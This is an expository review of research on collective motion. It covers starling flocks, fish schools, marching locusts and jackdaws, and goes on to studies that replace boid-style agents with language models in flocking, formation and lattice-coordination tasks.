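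Ballerini and colleagues argued that this helps a flock survive attacks. They sent simulated flocks of 200 agents past a predator. Flocks with a metric neighbourhood most often broke into five pieces, because an agent pushed out of range no longer had anyone to follow, while flocks with a topological neighbourhood most often stayed whole. The simulation shows an advantage that evolution could have favoured, but it doesn't show that evolution did favour it. The team also noted that trained pigeons can tell sets of objects apart by number only when there are fewer than seven, and suggested that starlings may be limited in how many neighbours they can track.

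The evidence for a topological neighbourhood is much stronger than a simulation that looks like a film of a flock, because the metric and topological hypotheses made different predictions and only the topological one's held. This evidence helps identify which neighbours a starling responds to, but not how it responds. *Visual sensory networks and effective information transfer in animal groups* adds that an animal responds to what it sees, so any rule based on distances or numbers of neighbours can only be a proxy for what the animal sees.

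### How much pairs of birds explain

In 2012, Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues, in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, used data on starlings to ask how much of a flock's order follows from agreement between close neighbours. They took a single number from each snapshot, the average agreement between the flight directions of neighbouring birds. Infinitely many models fit such a number. They chose the one that is otherwise as random as possible, known as the maximum entropy model:

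$$P(s_1, \dots, s_N) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{J}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in n_i} s_i \cdot s_j\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in bird $i$'s direction of flight, and the inner sum runs over that bird's nearest neighbours. The product $s_i \cdot s_j$ is 1 when two birds fly the same way and 0 when they fly at right angles, so the model gives a higher probability to flocks in which neighbours fly in similar directions. $J$ sets the strength of this effect, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets.

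Bialek and colleagues fitted $J$ and the number of neighbours to the data, and took the directions of the birds at the edge of the flock as given. The model had no other adjustable parameters. It correctly predicted how agreement between two birds changes with distance across the whole flock, and how the directions of four birds vary together. It also gave good predictions of the flight directions of individual birds inside the flock.

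This result is the strongest evidence for simple pairwise rules. They can explain the order across a whole flock without a leader or any bird that responds to the flock's overall shape.

The fit gave about 21 neighbours, three times as many as Ballerini and colleagues had found. Bialek and colleagues thought this was because the model treats the birds as fixed in place, whereas real birds keep changing neighbours and so spread their influence further. To check, they applied their method to a simulated flock in which they knew the number of neighbours, and the resulting estimate was about three times too high. Correcting for this error lowered the starling estimate to 7.8 neighbours, which agrees well with Ballerini and colleagues' figure. However, the simulated birds aligned with their neighbours by design, so the correction assumes that real starlings do something similar.

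The model describes which combinations of flight directions are likely, but not how the birds arrive at them. Bialek and colleagues warned that having as little structure as possible does not make a model correct. If each bird only chased the ones in front, neighbours would also end up flying the same way, and a snapshot might look much the same. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to see how an animal reacts from moment to moment, which is easier with fish in a tank.

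### Fish that follow

Two studies of this kind appeared back to back in the same journal in 2011. In *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish*, Katz, Tunstrom and colleagues tracked golden shiners in groups of two and three and mapped how a fish sped up, slowed down or turned depending on where the others were and how they moved. Changes of speed were a dominant part of how the fish interacted. They found "no evidence for explicit matching of body orientation". The shiners aligned as a result of attraction and repulsion.

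Most models calculate an agent's response to each neighbour separately and then average the results. In groups of three shiners, the third fish changed the response in ways that averaging could not reproduce, although pairwise responses still gave roughly the right arrangement of fish.

Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues filmed groups of two, four and eight mosquitofish for *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish*. A fish slowed down when a neighbour was less than about 6 centimetres ahead and sped up when one was that close behind. It turned towards neighbours and sped up to reach those farther ahead. Knowing which way a neighbour was pointing added little once the team knew where it was, and they found only weak evidence of an alignment rule.

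A fish can align with another without sensing its heading. Suppose a leader swims north at 10 centimetres per second. A follower starts 10 centimetres to the west and swims at the same speed, always straight towards the leader. At first it heads east, at a right angle to the leader's course. As the leader moves north, the follower turns northwards to keep swimming towards it. After about a second and a half, their headings differ by only 10 degrees. The polarisation of the pair has risen from 0.71 to almost 1, although the follower has used only the leader's position. The mosquitofish data fit this explanation, because a fish's direction best matched that of the fish in front after a delay of about a second.

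The most surprising result was how few neighbours affected a fish's movement. Herbert-Read and colleagues fitted a model of mosquitofish that separated the effects of the tank wall, the fish's own previous movement and each of its three nearest neighbours. The nearest fish, when 15 centimetres ahead, produced five times as much acceleration as the second nearest in the same place. Yet a fish's turns were just as strongly correlated with those of the second and third neighbours as with those of the first, because the neighbours were also responding to one another. Someone relying on correlations alone would have concluded that a mosquitofish responds to several others at once. The researchers therefore wondered whether their method would also show that birds respond to fewer neighbours than earlier studies had found, since those studies had relied on correlations or on the arrangement of neighbours.

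### A Turing test for schools of fish

Reynolds had relied on viewers to recognise a flock. Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015) turned that kind of judgement into an experiment in *A Turing test for collective motion*. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether people can tell it from a human.

Researchers filmed schools of 10 to 60 Pacific blue-eyes, small fish from eastern Australia, in a round tank. They then adapted the Vicsek model until it matched the schools on two standard measures, polarisation and the distance from each fish to its nearest neighbour. The match held for small and large fish and for different group sizes. To model large fish instead of small ones, they only had to increase the range over which the simulated fish interacted.

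In the test, players saw two windows, each with ten moving dots. The dots in one window followed the paths of real fish, and the dots in the other followed paths generated by the model. Players had to pick the real fish in six such pairs. The team first tried the test on 18 researchers who study collective motion, and they could tell the real fish from the simulated ones at their first attempt.

Then 1,775 members of the public played online. A player who guessed had a one in 64 chance of getting all six right and the same chance of getting all six wrong, so if everyone had guessed, about 55 players would have had one of these two scores. Significantly more did. A player who got all six wrong told the two kinds of motion apart as well as one who got all six right, but mistook the simulation for the real fish. So most players did not reliably pick out the real school, but many could see that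 the two differed.

The 119 people who played twice picked the real fish more often the second time. Players who got everything right commonly said that the dots were arranged differently and that their paths differed in smoothness.

The model had therefore matched the two measures but still differed from real fish in a way that people could see within seconds. The result is also evidence against judging a simulation by its appearance, since many players thought the simulated fish looked more real than the real ones. Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, found the same with films of human crowds. Students who saw real and simulated crowds side by side could separate the two kinds but could not say which was real, because they had an idealised view of how crowds behave. A simulation that looks right may therefore match viewers' expectations better than it matches real behaviour.

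### Why a pattern doesn't identify its rules

Different rules can give the same pattern because a measure such as polarisation does not show how each animal came to its heading. *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, a study of a robot among live zebrafish, also explains that reproducing the observed movements does not guarantee that the rules are right.

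One can put this in terms of probability. For two possible rules $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose an alignment rule produces a polarisation above 0.9 in 95 percent of runs and a pursuit rule does so in 90 percent. Observing this multiplies the odds in favour of alignment by only 1.06. If an experimenter instead finds a situation in which one rule produces a certain movement 90 percent of the time and the other only 10 percent, a single observation changes the odds by a factor of nine.

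More data of the same kind may not help, and a badly chosen measure can even favour the wrong rule. Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) demonstrated this in *Turing learning* with robots whose rules they had written themselves. In one task the robots gathered together, and in the other they pushed objects into clusters. Li and colleagues then tried to recover the rules from the robots' movements alone, without using what each robot had sensed. They proved that a standard method, which looks for the model with the smallest measured difference from the real robots, could not succeed for these behaviours because the wrong rule would get the best possible score.

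For example, suppose a robot turns 30 degrees left when its sensor detects nothing, which is 80 percent of the time, and 30 degrees right otherwise. A second robot with the same rule will detect things at different moments, so the two often turn in opposite directions, and the average squared difference between their turns is 1,152. A robot that always turns 18 degrees left, whatever it senses, differs from the first by only 576, so this measure rates its worthless rule as twice as good as the correct one.

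Li and colleagues' alternative, Turing Learning, does not need a measure chosen in advance. A program evolves two populations, one of models that imitate a robot and one of classifiers that distinguish imitations from real robots. It rewards models when classifiers mistake them for real robots, and it rewards classifiers for correct judgements. As the models improve, the classifiers have to detect the differences that remain. The method recovered the rules accurately in simulation and also worked with swarms of physical robots.

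Individual paths can therefore contain enough information to solve this inverse problem, even when a conventional measure discards it. The robots were an easy case, however, because they were all identical and each reacted directly to its current sensor reading. Animals differ from one another, remember things and change their minds, so biologists can learn more from experiments in which rival rules predict different movements.

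### Locusts between two bands

The most thorough experiments of this kind are on the desert locust. Young locusts cannot fly, and they march across the ground in enormous bands. In 2006, Buhl and colleagues reported that locusts in a ring-shaped arena went from disorder to marching in one direction as their density rose. This seemed to confirm the Vicsek model, but because density and order rose together, the experiment could not show which of them made a locust march with the others.

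In 2025, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues used fieldwork and virtual reality to test models of collective motion in locusts, and reported the results in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*. The models included the zone model of Iain Couzin, who was a member of the team.

The team began in Kenya in February 2020, during the largest outbreak in East Africa for years. They caught marching locusts, altered one of their senses and put them back in the band. Locusts with clipped antennae, which could no longer smell properly, soon marched with the rest. So did those that could no longer detect polarised light, which locusts might use as a compass. The team also completely painted over the eyes of 114 locusts. These kept moving, but in random directions, even when others bumped into them. Locusts therefore need vision to march together.

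In the laboratory, Sayin and colleagues let a locust walk freely on a device that kept it in place, surrounded by a projected band of 64 virtual locusts. Over 421 trials, they independently varied the band's density, from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, and its order, from 0 (random headings) to 1 (identical headings). The real locust's tendency to march with the band depended strongly on order but not significantly on density. It joined even a few virtual locusts when they all went the same way, whereas a dense but disorderly crowd had no common direction for it to follow.

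This contradicted the 2006 result, so the team reanalysed the older data. Once they allowed for the statistical effects of different group sizes, they found no dependence on density there either, which removed the best-known evidence that a marching swarm undergoes a Vicsek-style transition.

Next they tested a common explanation of how insects align: the optomotor response, which makes many animals turn with a pattern drifting across their field of view. If this response made locusts march together, locusts raised in a crowd should show it more strongly than solitary locusts, which are raised alone and avoid company. Both kinds turned with a field of moving dots, the solitary ones slightly more. Only the crowd-raised locusts marched with a virtual band, so responding to other locusts is evidently different from responding to visual motion.

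The clearest test of alignment put a real locust midway between two virtual bands marching in the same direction. In a model with attraction and alignment, the pulls to the left and right cancel out, so the locust should march forward with the bands. It should also march forward if it responds to the drifting pattern on either side. Instead, real locusts mostly walked sideways towards one of the bands, whether the bands were 8 or 50 centimetres away. Each virtual locust lasted only a tenth of a second before another replaced it, so the real one could not fix on a single target.

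Locusts march in the same direction as others in front of them. A locust just behind a departing band followed it, and a locust with a single virtual companion ahead followed it closely. Recordings of 2,000 real locusts in an arena showed similar pursuit. Like the mosquitofish, locusts can align by following others, without a separate rule for alignment.

#### Choosing a direction

To explain these choices, Sayin and colleagues used a ring attractor, a model of nerve cells arranged in a circle so that each stands for one direction around the animal. It works like this:

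1. Each locust in view excites the cells that stand for its direction, which creates a bump of activity there.
2. Cells close together on the ring excite each other, and cells far apart inhibit each other.
3. Bumps that are close together merge into one between them, while bumps that are far apart compete until one wins.
4. The animal moves in the direction of the remaining bump.

Suppose a locust follows two others that walk side by side, 10 centimetres ahead. If they are 2 centimetres to either side of its path, they appear 11 degrees to its left and right, and it may aim between them. If they are 20 centimetres to either side, they appear at 63 degrees, and it may have to choose one. The model predicts that the follower will switch suddenly from aiming between them to choosing one as they move apart. Sayin and colleagues found such a switch in eleven locusts that followed pairs of virtual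 ones. The model also accounts for the band, since a simulated group in which every agent has a ring attractor can develop coordinated marching.

The evidence against explicit alignment is strong, because several experiments with different designs support the same conclusion. The evidence for the ring attractor is weaker. Biologists have found circuits of this kind in insects, but nobody has yet described the circuit that a locust uses to follow its neighbours. Any other mechanism that averages similar directions and chooses between different ones would produce the same walks, so a single animal's path doesn't identify the rules behind it any more than a group's pattern does.

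Sayin and colleagues call their model a minimal form of cognition and describe locusts as "probabilistic decision-making entities" rather than self-propelled particles. A locust that picks one of two bands makes a choice in a fuller sense than a bead turned by the surrounding liquid. But each locust makes its own choice, and the experiments give no reason to think that the band as a whole decides anything.

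### What is left of the older models

These results rule out explicit alignment only for marching desert locusts, and some other species do seem to have it. Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014), in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, contrast the weak alignment in the two 2011 fish studies with strong, explicit alignment in pigeons. Calovi, Litchinko and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling and modeling interactions in fish with burst-and-coast swimming*, found separate alignment and attraction responses in fish that swim in short bursts. *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups* describes a model of barred flagtails, based on pairs and groups of five, in which the fish respond to each other's orientation as well as position. According to *The impact of individual perceptual and cognitive factors on collective states*,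 the flagtails' alignment response grows roughly in proportion to the school's speed.

| Animal | Explicit alignment | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starling | consistent with it | flight directions in snapshots |
| Pigeon | strong | responses to neighbours in flight |
| Barred flagtail | yes, stronger at higher speed | swimming tracks |
| Rummy-nose tetra | yes | swimming tracks |
| Mosquitofish | weak | swimming tracks |
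| Golden shiner | none found | swimming tracks |
| Desert locust | none found | experiments with virtual bands |

The evidence is strongest for locusts, because only they were tested in a situation where alignment and pursuit predicted clearly different movements. Some of the other entries may change when somebody runs a similar experiment.

The studies all support the older models' most general claim, that animals can move together by responding to others near them, without a leader or a view of the whole group. The fish studies also found attraction at a distance and avoidance close up. However, shiners and mosquitofish interact largely by changing speed, which contradicts the constant speed assumed in the Vicsek and Couzin models. The number of neighbours an animal follows also seems to vary by species. Starlings appear to follow six or seven, and mosquitofish mostly one. *Swimming with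 robots*, a 2026 review, still lists which rules fish follow, and which neighbours influence them most, among the key questions.

### The same animal can change its rules

Part of the disagreement may arise because animals respond differently in different situations. Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, filmed wild jackdaws in Cornwall with four cameras. They recorded six flocks flying to their evening roost. They also played recordings of the calls jackdaws use to summon each other against a predator, and filmed ten flocks that gathered over a model predator.

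A jackdaw flying to its roost responded to its seven or eight nearest neighbours, however far away they were. When mobbing a predator, it responded to the birds within about 5 metres. As the Vicsek model predicts, sparse mobbing flocks were disorderly and dense ones flew as a unit. Their polarisation grew as the density to the power 0.37, so doubling the density raised it by about 29 percent. Jackdaws therefore show the transition that Sayin and colleagues could not find in locusts, but only when they are mobbing.

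The roosting flocks were highly ordered at every density, but Ling and colleagues accept that this may be partly because all the birds were flying to the same place. The arrangement of neighbours is better evidence for a change of rule. It depended mainly on the neighbours' rank in order of nearness in the roosting flocks, and on their distance in the flocks mobbing a predator. The team suggested that a mobbing bird can attend to the predator if it needn't keep track of distant flockmates, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

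Fish and bats also adjust how they move in groups when conditions change. In *Collective order and group structure of shoaling fish*, Schaerf, Wilson and colleagues (2024) exposed mosquitofish to five levels of threat from a predatory perch, set partly by how hungry the perch was. The groups switched between kinds of formation at different rates at each level. In *Gray bats heighten their response to social cues when navigating group flight*, Aung and colleagues (November 2026) filmed a wild colony in three dimensions as the bats flew their usual route to feed. The bats stayed near a wall and spread out when they flew in groups. When the team put new obstacles in the way, a simulation needed stronger repulsion between bats to fit the flight paths.

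Companions seem to matter more to a bat, rather than less, when it has an obstacle to avoid, perhaps because a colony that navigates by sound has to cope with echoes from the obstacles as well as the calls of other bats. The change in behaviour is good evidence because the obstacles were a real intervention. The stronger repulsion is inferred from the simulation, and another kind of model might describe the change differently.

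A model with fixed settings, such as Boids, can at best describe such an animal in one situation.

### A live fish meets its model

A stricter test lets a real animal interact with the model. Escobedo, Reynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish*, did this with rummy-nose tetras. They filmed pairs in a bowl about half a metre wide and worked out how each fish's acceleration depended on its depth, the wall and the other fish. The responses included attraction and alignment, and alignment was strongest when the neighbour was in front. Two simulated fish with these responses reproduced the speeds, distances and headings of real pairs very closely.

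They then replaced one fish with a virtual one, projected onto the inside of the bowl so that it appeared to swim in the water. A camera tracked the live fish, and the model controlled how the virtual fish responded. The team measured how well the two coordinated by averaging the cosine of the difference between their headings. This average is 1 if they always swim the same way and about 0 if their headings are unrelated.

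| Pair | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two live fish | 0.59 |
| Live fish and virtual copy | 0.03 |
| Live fish and faster virtual copy | 0.29 |
| Live fish and faster virtual fish that ignored it | 0.35 |

In a comparison by Escobedo and colleagues, one model matched real pairs of fish on every measure. When that model controlled a virtual fish swimming with a live one, almost all the agreement in heading disappeared. The likely reason is that the live fish swam at about 8 centimetres per second instead of 5 and turned more sharply, so the virtual fish could not accelerate enough to keep up. The projector may have caused the higher speed by making the bowl brighter. Raising the virtual fish's preferred speed restored about half the agreement.

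The researchers regard the experiments as validation of the interaction rules, since each live fish followed its virtual partner and adjusted to it. That is reasonable for attraction, because the live fish stayed much closer to their virtual partners than they would have by chance. The evidence for alignment is weaker. The live fish aligned slightly better with a partner that ignored them than with one that responded, because the unresponsive partner seldom turned round and was easy to follow. Good alignment in this test therefore doesn't require the virtual fish to have the right social rules, or any social rules.

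### Spacing without a rule

Animals in some formations may not need a rule to keep their spacing. *Modeling flying formations as flow-mediated matter* (Mavroyiakoumou, Wu and Ristroph, 2025), the work behind a New York University report of July 2026, models flyers that flap their wings one behind another in a line. The flyers cannot see each other or steer. Each leaves a wake of rising and falling air or water, and the flyer behind moves through it.

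In the model, a flyer's thrust depends on how fast its wing moves up or down relative to the flow around it:

$$\text{thrust}_n \propto \left[V_n(t) - V_{n-1}(t_n)\,e^{-(t-t_n)/\tau}\right]^2.$$

$V_n$ is the vertical speed of flyer $n$'s wing, and $t_n$ is the earlier moment when the flyer ahead was at the same place. The exponential term makes the wake fade over a time $\tau$. A wing that moves in step with the wake meets little resistance and produces little thrust, while one that moves against the wake produces more thrust.

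For two flyers that flap in the same way, in a wake that doesn't fade, the follower's thrust averaged over a wingbeat is

$$2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi g}{\lambda}\right)$$

times what it would be alone. Here $g$ is the gap between the flyers and $\lambda$ the distance they travel in one wingbeat. If $\lambda$ is 12 centimetres and the gap is 14, the follower has exactly the thrust it needs to match the leader's speed. If it drops back to 15 centimetres, its thrust doubles and it catches up. If it creeps forward to 13, its thrust falls to about a quarter and it drops back. It would be equally stable at 26 centimetres, 38 and so on, one wingbeat's travel farther back each time.

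The flow thus holds the two flyers together as a spring would, though neither perceives the other. In longer lines, a push to one flyer travels backwards from neighbour to neighbour and grows on the way. Even the jolts from flapping can start this, so real birds in a long line would presumably have to make corrections themselves.

Mavroyiakoumou and colleagues checked the model against mechanical flapping foils, not live animals. The model can't explain starling flocks because, as Ballerini and colleagues pointed out, a wake acts over a fixed distance in metres, whereas the arrangement of starlings stays the same when the flock spreads out. Ballerini's group left open the possibility that migrating birds are different. Measuring the gaps between migrating birds at different speeds and flapping rates could test this. If the wake sets the gaps, they should grow and shrink with the distance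 covered per wingbeat, whereas birds that keep their distance by eye would have no reason to change it.

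## Language models take the place of the simple agents (2025 to 2026)

A boid follows a few simple rules written in code. Around 2024, researchers began replacing boids with large language models. At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words, the model outputs a move, and the program carries it out. A language model can also do algebra, plan a route and explain its choices. Researchers can give it the same limited view as a boid to find out what a group gains from having more capable members.

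### Two meanings of "swarm"

Many products described as swarms of LLM agents don't work like this. In OpenAI's Swarm, an experimental framework for building such systems, a developer can assign each agent a specialised task in a prompt, the text that instructs the model. For a shop's help service, the developer might have one agent sort customers' messages and pass refund requests to another. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat point out in *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) that in research on animals and robots, "swarm" instead means many simple agents that interact locally.

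Two benchmarks share the name SwarmBench. In the 2025 benchmark, agents have a narrow view and no leader. In the 2026 one, an "orchestrator" model directs a pool of subagents, whereas a flock has no such director. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the clearer labels "role-based" and "emergent" interaction. Only emergent interaction can be compared with flocking.

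### Boids by prompt

Rahman and colleagues built two versions of Boids. In the ordinary version, Python code computes Reynolds' three rules. In the other, each boid sends a GPT model three prompts per step, one for each rule. The cohesion prompt tells the model to "move slightly toward the average position of nearby boids" within a set radius. The model therefore only has to work out a turn from a loose English description of the rule, not discover how to flock.

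The team ran three boids for five steps, 30 times, using 1,350 prompts in all. The runs took about 1,054 seconds, compared with 3.5 for ordinary code. At this rate, one frame of an eighty-boid flock would need 240 prompts and take about three minutes if the program sent them one at a time, compared with 95 seconds on Reynolds' workstation in 1987. The LLM boids were also worse than the ordinary ones at staying together and keeping their distance, and they varied more from run to run. Three boids and five steps are too few to show whether a flock would have formed.

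The same team's simulated ants seem to show the opposite. In the last phase of an 18-step run, LLM ants took the shorter of two paths every time, while ordinary ants took it 73 percent of the time. But the LLM ants' advantage came largely from instructions people wrote in the prompt, which told the model which phase it was in and that it should explore early and favour the better path late. With an earlier prompt that gave only basic information about the paths, the LLM ants didn't explore at all. The ordinary ants reached about 98 percent when the team gave them 200 steps, and even 500 steps took a third of a second, compared with 54 seconds for the LLM ants' 18 steps.

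In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025) took a standard version of Boids with 30 birds and let GPT-4o steer five of them. Their prompt left a little more to the model, naming the three flocking principles with only a phrase of explanation for each. At first the program could not read most of the replies. The team then required a fixed format, explained that headings work like those on a compass, asked for reasoning before the answer, and told the model to turn the shorter way round. Only the fifth version of the prompt produced large, stable flocks comparable to those of the ordinary program.

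Even then, the model could get the rules wrong without anyone noticing. In a sample reply that the team printed, a bird's only neighbour lies almost due south, at about 172 degrees, and is flying on a heading of 248 degrees. For cohesion the bird should turn towards the neighbour's position, but the model used the neighbour's heading. The turn still came out right because both directions were clockwise from the bird's own heading and the prompt limited the turn to 3 degrees.

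### Correct plans that don't fit together

Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a group can fail even when every member reasons correctly. In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking* (2024), agents that were supposed to form circles, triangles and lines only converged on a single point. Li and Zhou, who had both worked on that project, tried again in *LLM-Flock* (2025) with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Each robot used its own copy of a model to plan the whole formation and pick a place in it.

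Suppose three robots have to form an equilateral triangle around a given point. The triangle can face any direction, so each robot can plan a different correct triangle, and two robots may head for almost the same corner. In simulation, robots that followed their own plans ended up bunched together or badly placed. Li and Zhou then added an ordinary algorithm in which each robot counts the others within radio range and adopts the plan of a neighbour with more connections than its own. Robots using GPT-5 then consistently formed the exact shape, about as well as conventional controllers do.

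The models supplied the shapes, but ordinary code was needed to avoid collisions as well as to reach agreement. Li and Zhou told three models which robot should give way, then ran ten trials of each model with ten robots. Robots collided in four trials with GPT-5, four with Claude 4.5 and six with DeepSeek-R1. The collisions stopped once a program checked every move, prompted the model again if the move was unsafe, and kept the robot still if three more attempts failed. A step could take more than ten seconds, and the team's flights with real drones left out this delay.

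### A benchmark with a flock's limits

SwarmBench removed most of this help. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) placed agents on a grid where each saw only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it and could broadcast a short anonymous message to nearby agents. They tested thirteen models on five tasks: catching prey, synchronising, gathering food, flocking and pushing an obstacle out of the way.

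Flocking generally had the highest scores, although each task has its own scoring, so this doesn't prove that it was the easiest. No model did best at everything, and only two ever scored above zero at pushing the obstacle. Ruan and colleagues named four ways in which groups failed:

- Movement bias: agents kept heading in one direction whatever the task required.
- Information silo: a cluster of agents interacted with each other but not with the rest.
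- Traffic jam: agents crowded together and blocked the way to food or the nest.
- Memory of a goldfish: agents lost track of places they had not seen recently.

The benchmark may have caused the last failure, since by default an agent's memory held only its last five views. Messages strongly influenced what an agent did next, but their content had little to do with whether the group succeeded. The agents' movements were a better predictor of success.

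Those thirteen models are now well out of date. In September 2026, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, returned to three of the tasks (catching prey, gathering food and synchronising) with larger groups. Their combined scores were:

| How agents coordinate | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Plain messages | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Hand-written local rule | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
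| Learned local rule | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.04 |

With 64 agents, plain messages gave much worse results than no messages. A hand-written rule for signals that fade with time beat plain messages at every group size. The best results came from Waggle, a model trained on GPT-4o's decisions to follow one local rule shared by every agent. The rule covers what to do, what to pass on and when to drop an earlier commitment. An agent has no role and is not shown lasting names or the size of the group.

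Waggle therefore returns to the design of Boids, except that the rule is learned through training. People still wrote the code that carries the signals and lets agents reverse a commitment. When the team removed the ability to reverse commitments, the groups could no longer recover after new evidence contradicted their choice.

### Eighty-one agents and a die

The physicist Yong Wang ran the most revealing test with current models in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) describes the test. Each agent's turn is a fresh query that describes only the agent's own state, its neighbours' states and the goal. The agents cannot send messages or remember anything, and all get the same question.

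In the main task, 81 agents occupy a nine-by-nine triangular lattice whose edges wrap round. Each agent has six neighbours and takes one of three roles, A, B or C. Neighbours in the same role conflict, and the goal is to have no conflicts. Anyone who could see the whole lattice could achieve this by laying out the roles in a regular pattern. But there are six such patterns, one for each way of assigning the three roles to three sets of sites, so patches of the lattice can settle on different patterns and conflict where they meet.

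An agent at such a border can get stuck. For example, an agent in role C might have three neighbours in A, two in B and one in C. It has one conflict if it stays, two if it switches to B and three if it switches to A. Staying is best for that agent, but if every agent reasons like this, the lattice freezes with conflicts left over. To remove them, some agents have to make switches that temporarily create more conflicts.

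Random moves can do this, but the models don't produce them unaided. In an earlier test, Wang told each agent that it was an atom-sized magnet at a certain temperature. Such a magnet should sometimes point in the less likely direction, but all four models always chose the more likely one, even though two of them first worked out the correct probability. One model wrote that it had "no random number generator". Wang therefore offered the agents a die, a tool that picks a role at random using weights the agent chooses. The prompt said the die was optional and gave no advice about when to use it.

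Before running the lattice, Wang put single agents in the stuck position and counted how often they left it on a weighted roll.

| Model | Left the stuck position | Conflicts left on the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 of 96 times | 0, reached in round 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 496 | 17 after 40 rounds |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 2,096 | 17 after 40 rounds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 2,096 | 22 after 40 rounds |

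Without the die, no model ever left. With it, Opus 5.5 gave an average weight of 0.74 to staying, 0.26 to accepting one extra conflict and 0.003 to accepting two. On the lattice, its conflicts fell overall but sometimes rose along the way. They also reached zero from a second starting position, in round 34. An agent without a conflict never rolled the die, so the solved lattice stayed solved. Noise at a fixed level would eventually have disturbed it.

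#### What the model added

All four models interpreted the goal correctly and picked roles with few conflicts. Only Opus 5.5 regularly took a chance when it was stuck, without being told to. No agent had information about which of the six patterns the others were forming, but one pattern came to cover the lattice because each agent's choice limited which roles suited its neighbours. Wang supplied the goal, the die and a schedule that kept neighbours from changing roles at the same time.

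The task needed very little of the model's ability, however. Wang also ran the lattice with a short program in place of the models. The program picks the role with the fewest conflicts, but makes random exceptions at two rates measured from single agents: how often an agent leaves the stuck position, and how often it changes role for no reason. With the rates for Opus 5.5, the program cleared all conflicts within 40 rounds in 94 percent of runs. With the other models' rates, it did so in at most 8 percent. Programmers have long written such rules by hand; Opus 5.5's contribution was finding a good one from a statement of the goal.

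The model's stated reason was only partly right. When Wang asked for an explanation, the model justified every move out of the stuck position by arguing that the neighbour in the same role faced the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both stayed. That argument makes sense for agents that move simultaneously and cannot talk. On the lattice, where neighbours took turns, the roll helped simply because it got an agent out of a dead end.

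### Twelve agents sort themselves into lanes

Wang's other task is closer to flocking. Twelve agents, six in each direction, travel round a circular track with three lanes. The prompt calls them birds. Each lane has 40 cells, and an agent sees all three lanes from two cells behind it to two cells ahead. It can go straight ahead, move ahead into a neighbouring lane or stay where it is. All the agents move at once, and moves that would clash don't happen. The goal is for all the agents to travel smoothly with few clashes, and the prompt doesn't mention one-way lanes.

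Wang ran Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra with and without the die, from two starting arrangements, for 100 rounds each. In five of the eight runs, every lane was one-way by the end and all twelve agents moved in each of the last 20 rounds. These were all four Opus 5.5 runs and one GPT-6.2 Astra run with the die. The lane directions were not always the same between runs, so they weren't built into the prompt.

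Two agents that meet head-on can pass only if they choose different moves. They are copies of one model, but they often answer differently because they usually see different surroundings. If neither gets through and nothing around them changes, they face the same question again. When this happened, Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. As a result, an average of about three of the twelve GPT-6.2 Astra agents were stuck in each round without the die, compared with fewer than 1.5 with it. The Opus 5.5 lanes settled later with the die than without it, in round 76 instead of 62 from one start and round 72 instead of 49 from the other. Each condition was run only once, so this difference could be chance.

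The models made sensible moves under rules they had only just been given. The sorting came from the encounters, because an agent has good reason to change lanes when it faces oncoming traffic and little reason when the agents around it are going the same way. As Wang notes, one-way lanes also form among pedestrians and among tiny particles driven through a liquid in opposite directions, so the lanes alone are not a sign of reasoning.

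### When agreement is not coordination

Wang's program randomly reassigned the letters A, B and C to the roles in every query, because a model may be biased towards one letter. This precaution matters for any group of copies of the same model.

Suppose ten drones approach a pillar, each steered by a copy of the same model. Either side is safe, but the model has a slight bias towards the word "left", so all ten go left. Their polarisation is 1, and a spectator would say they had coordinated. If the experimenter stops them from sensing one another, they still all go left. If the prompt then uses "left" as the name for the right-hand side, they all go right. The drones agree because they are copies, and none has influenced another.

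De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a way to measure the two causes separately. Agents on a square lattice each hold the state "yes" or "no". The program picks one at a time, gives it the states of its four neighbours and asks which state it would like to have. De Nobili fitted the answers with

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2\,(h + Jk).$$

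Here $k$ is the number of neighbours with "yes" minus the number with "no", $J$ is the strength of their influence, and $h$ is the model's own preference for "yes".

The preference was much stronger than the influence in all three models tested. The neighbours had most influence on Llama 3.1, for which $J$ was about 0.35 and $h$ about 2.8 at the lowest setting for randomness. If all four neighbours hold "no", $k$ is −4 and the right-hand side is 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still answers "yes" about 94 percent of the time. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference".

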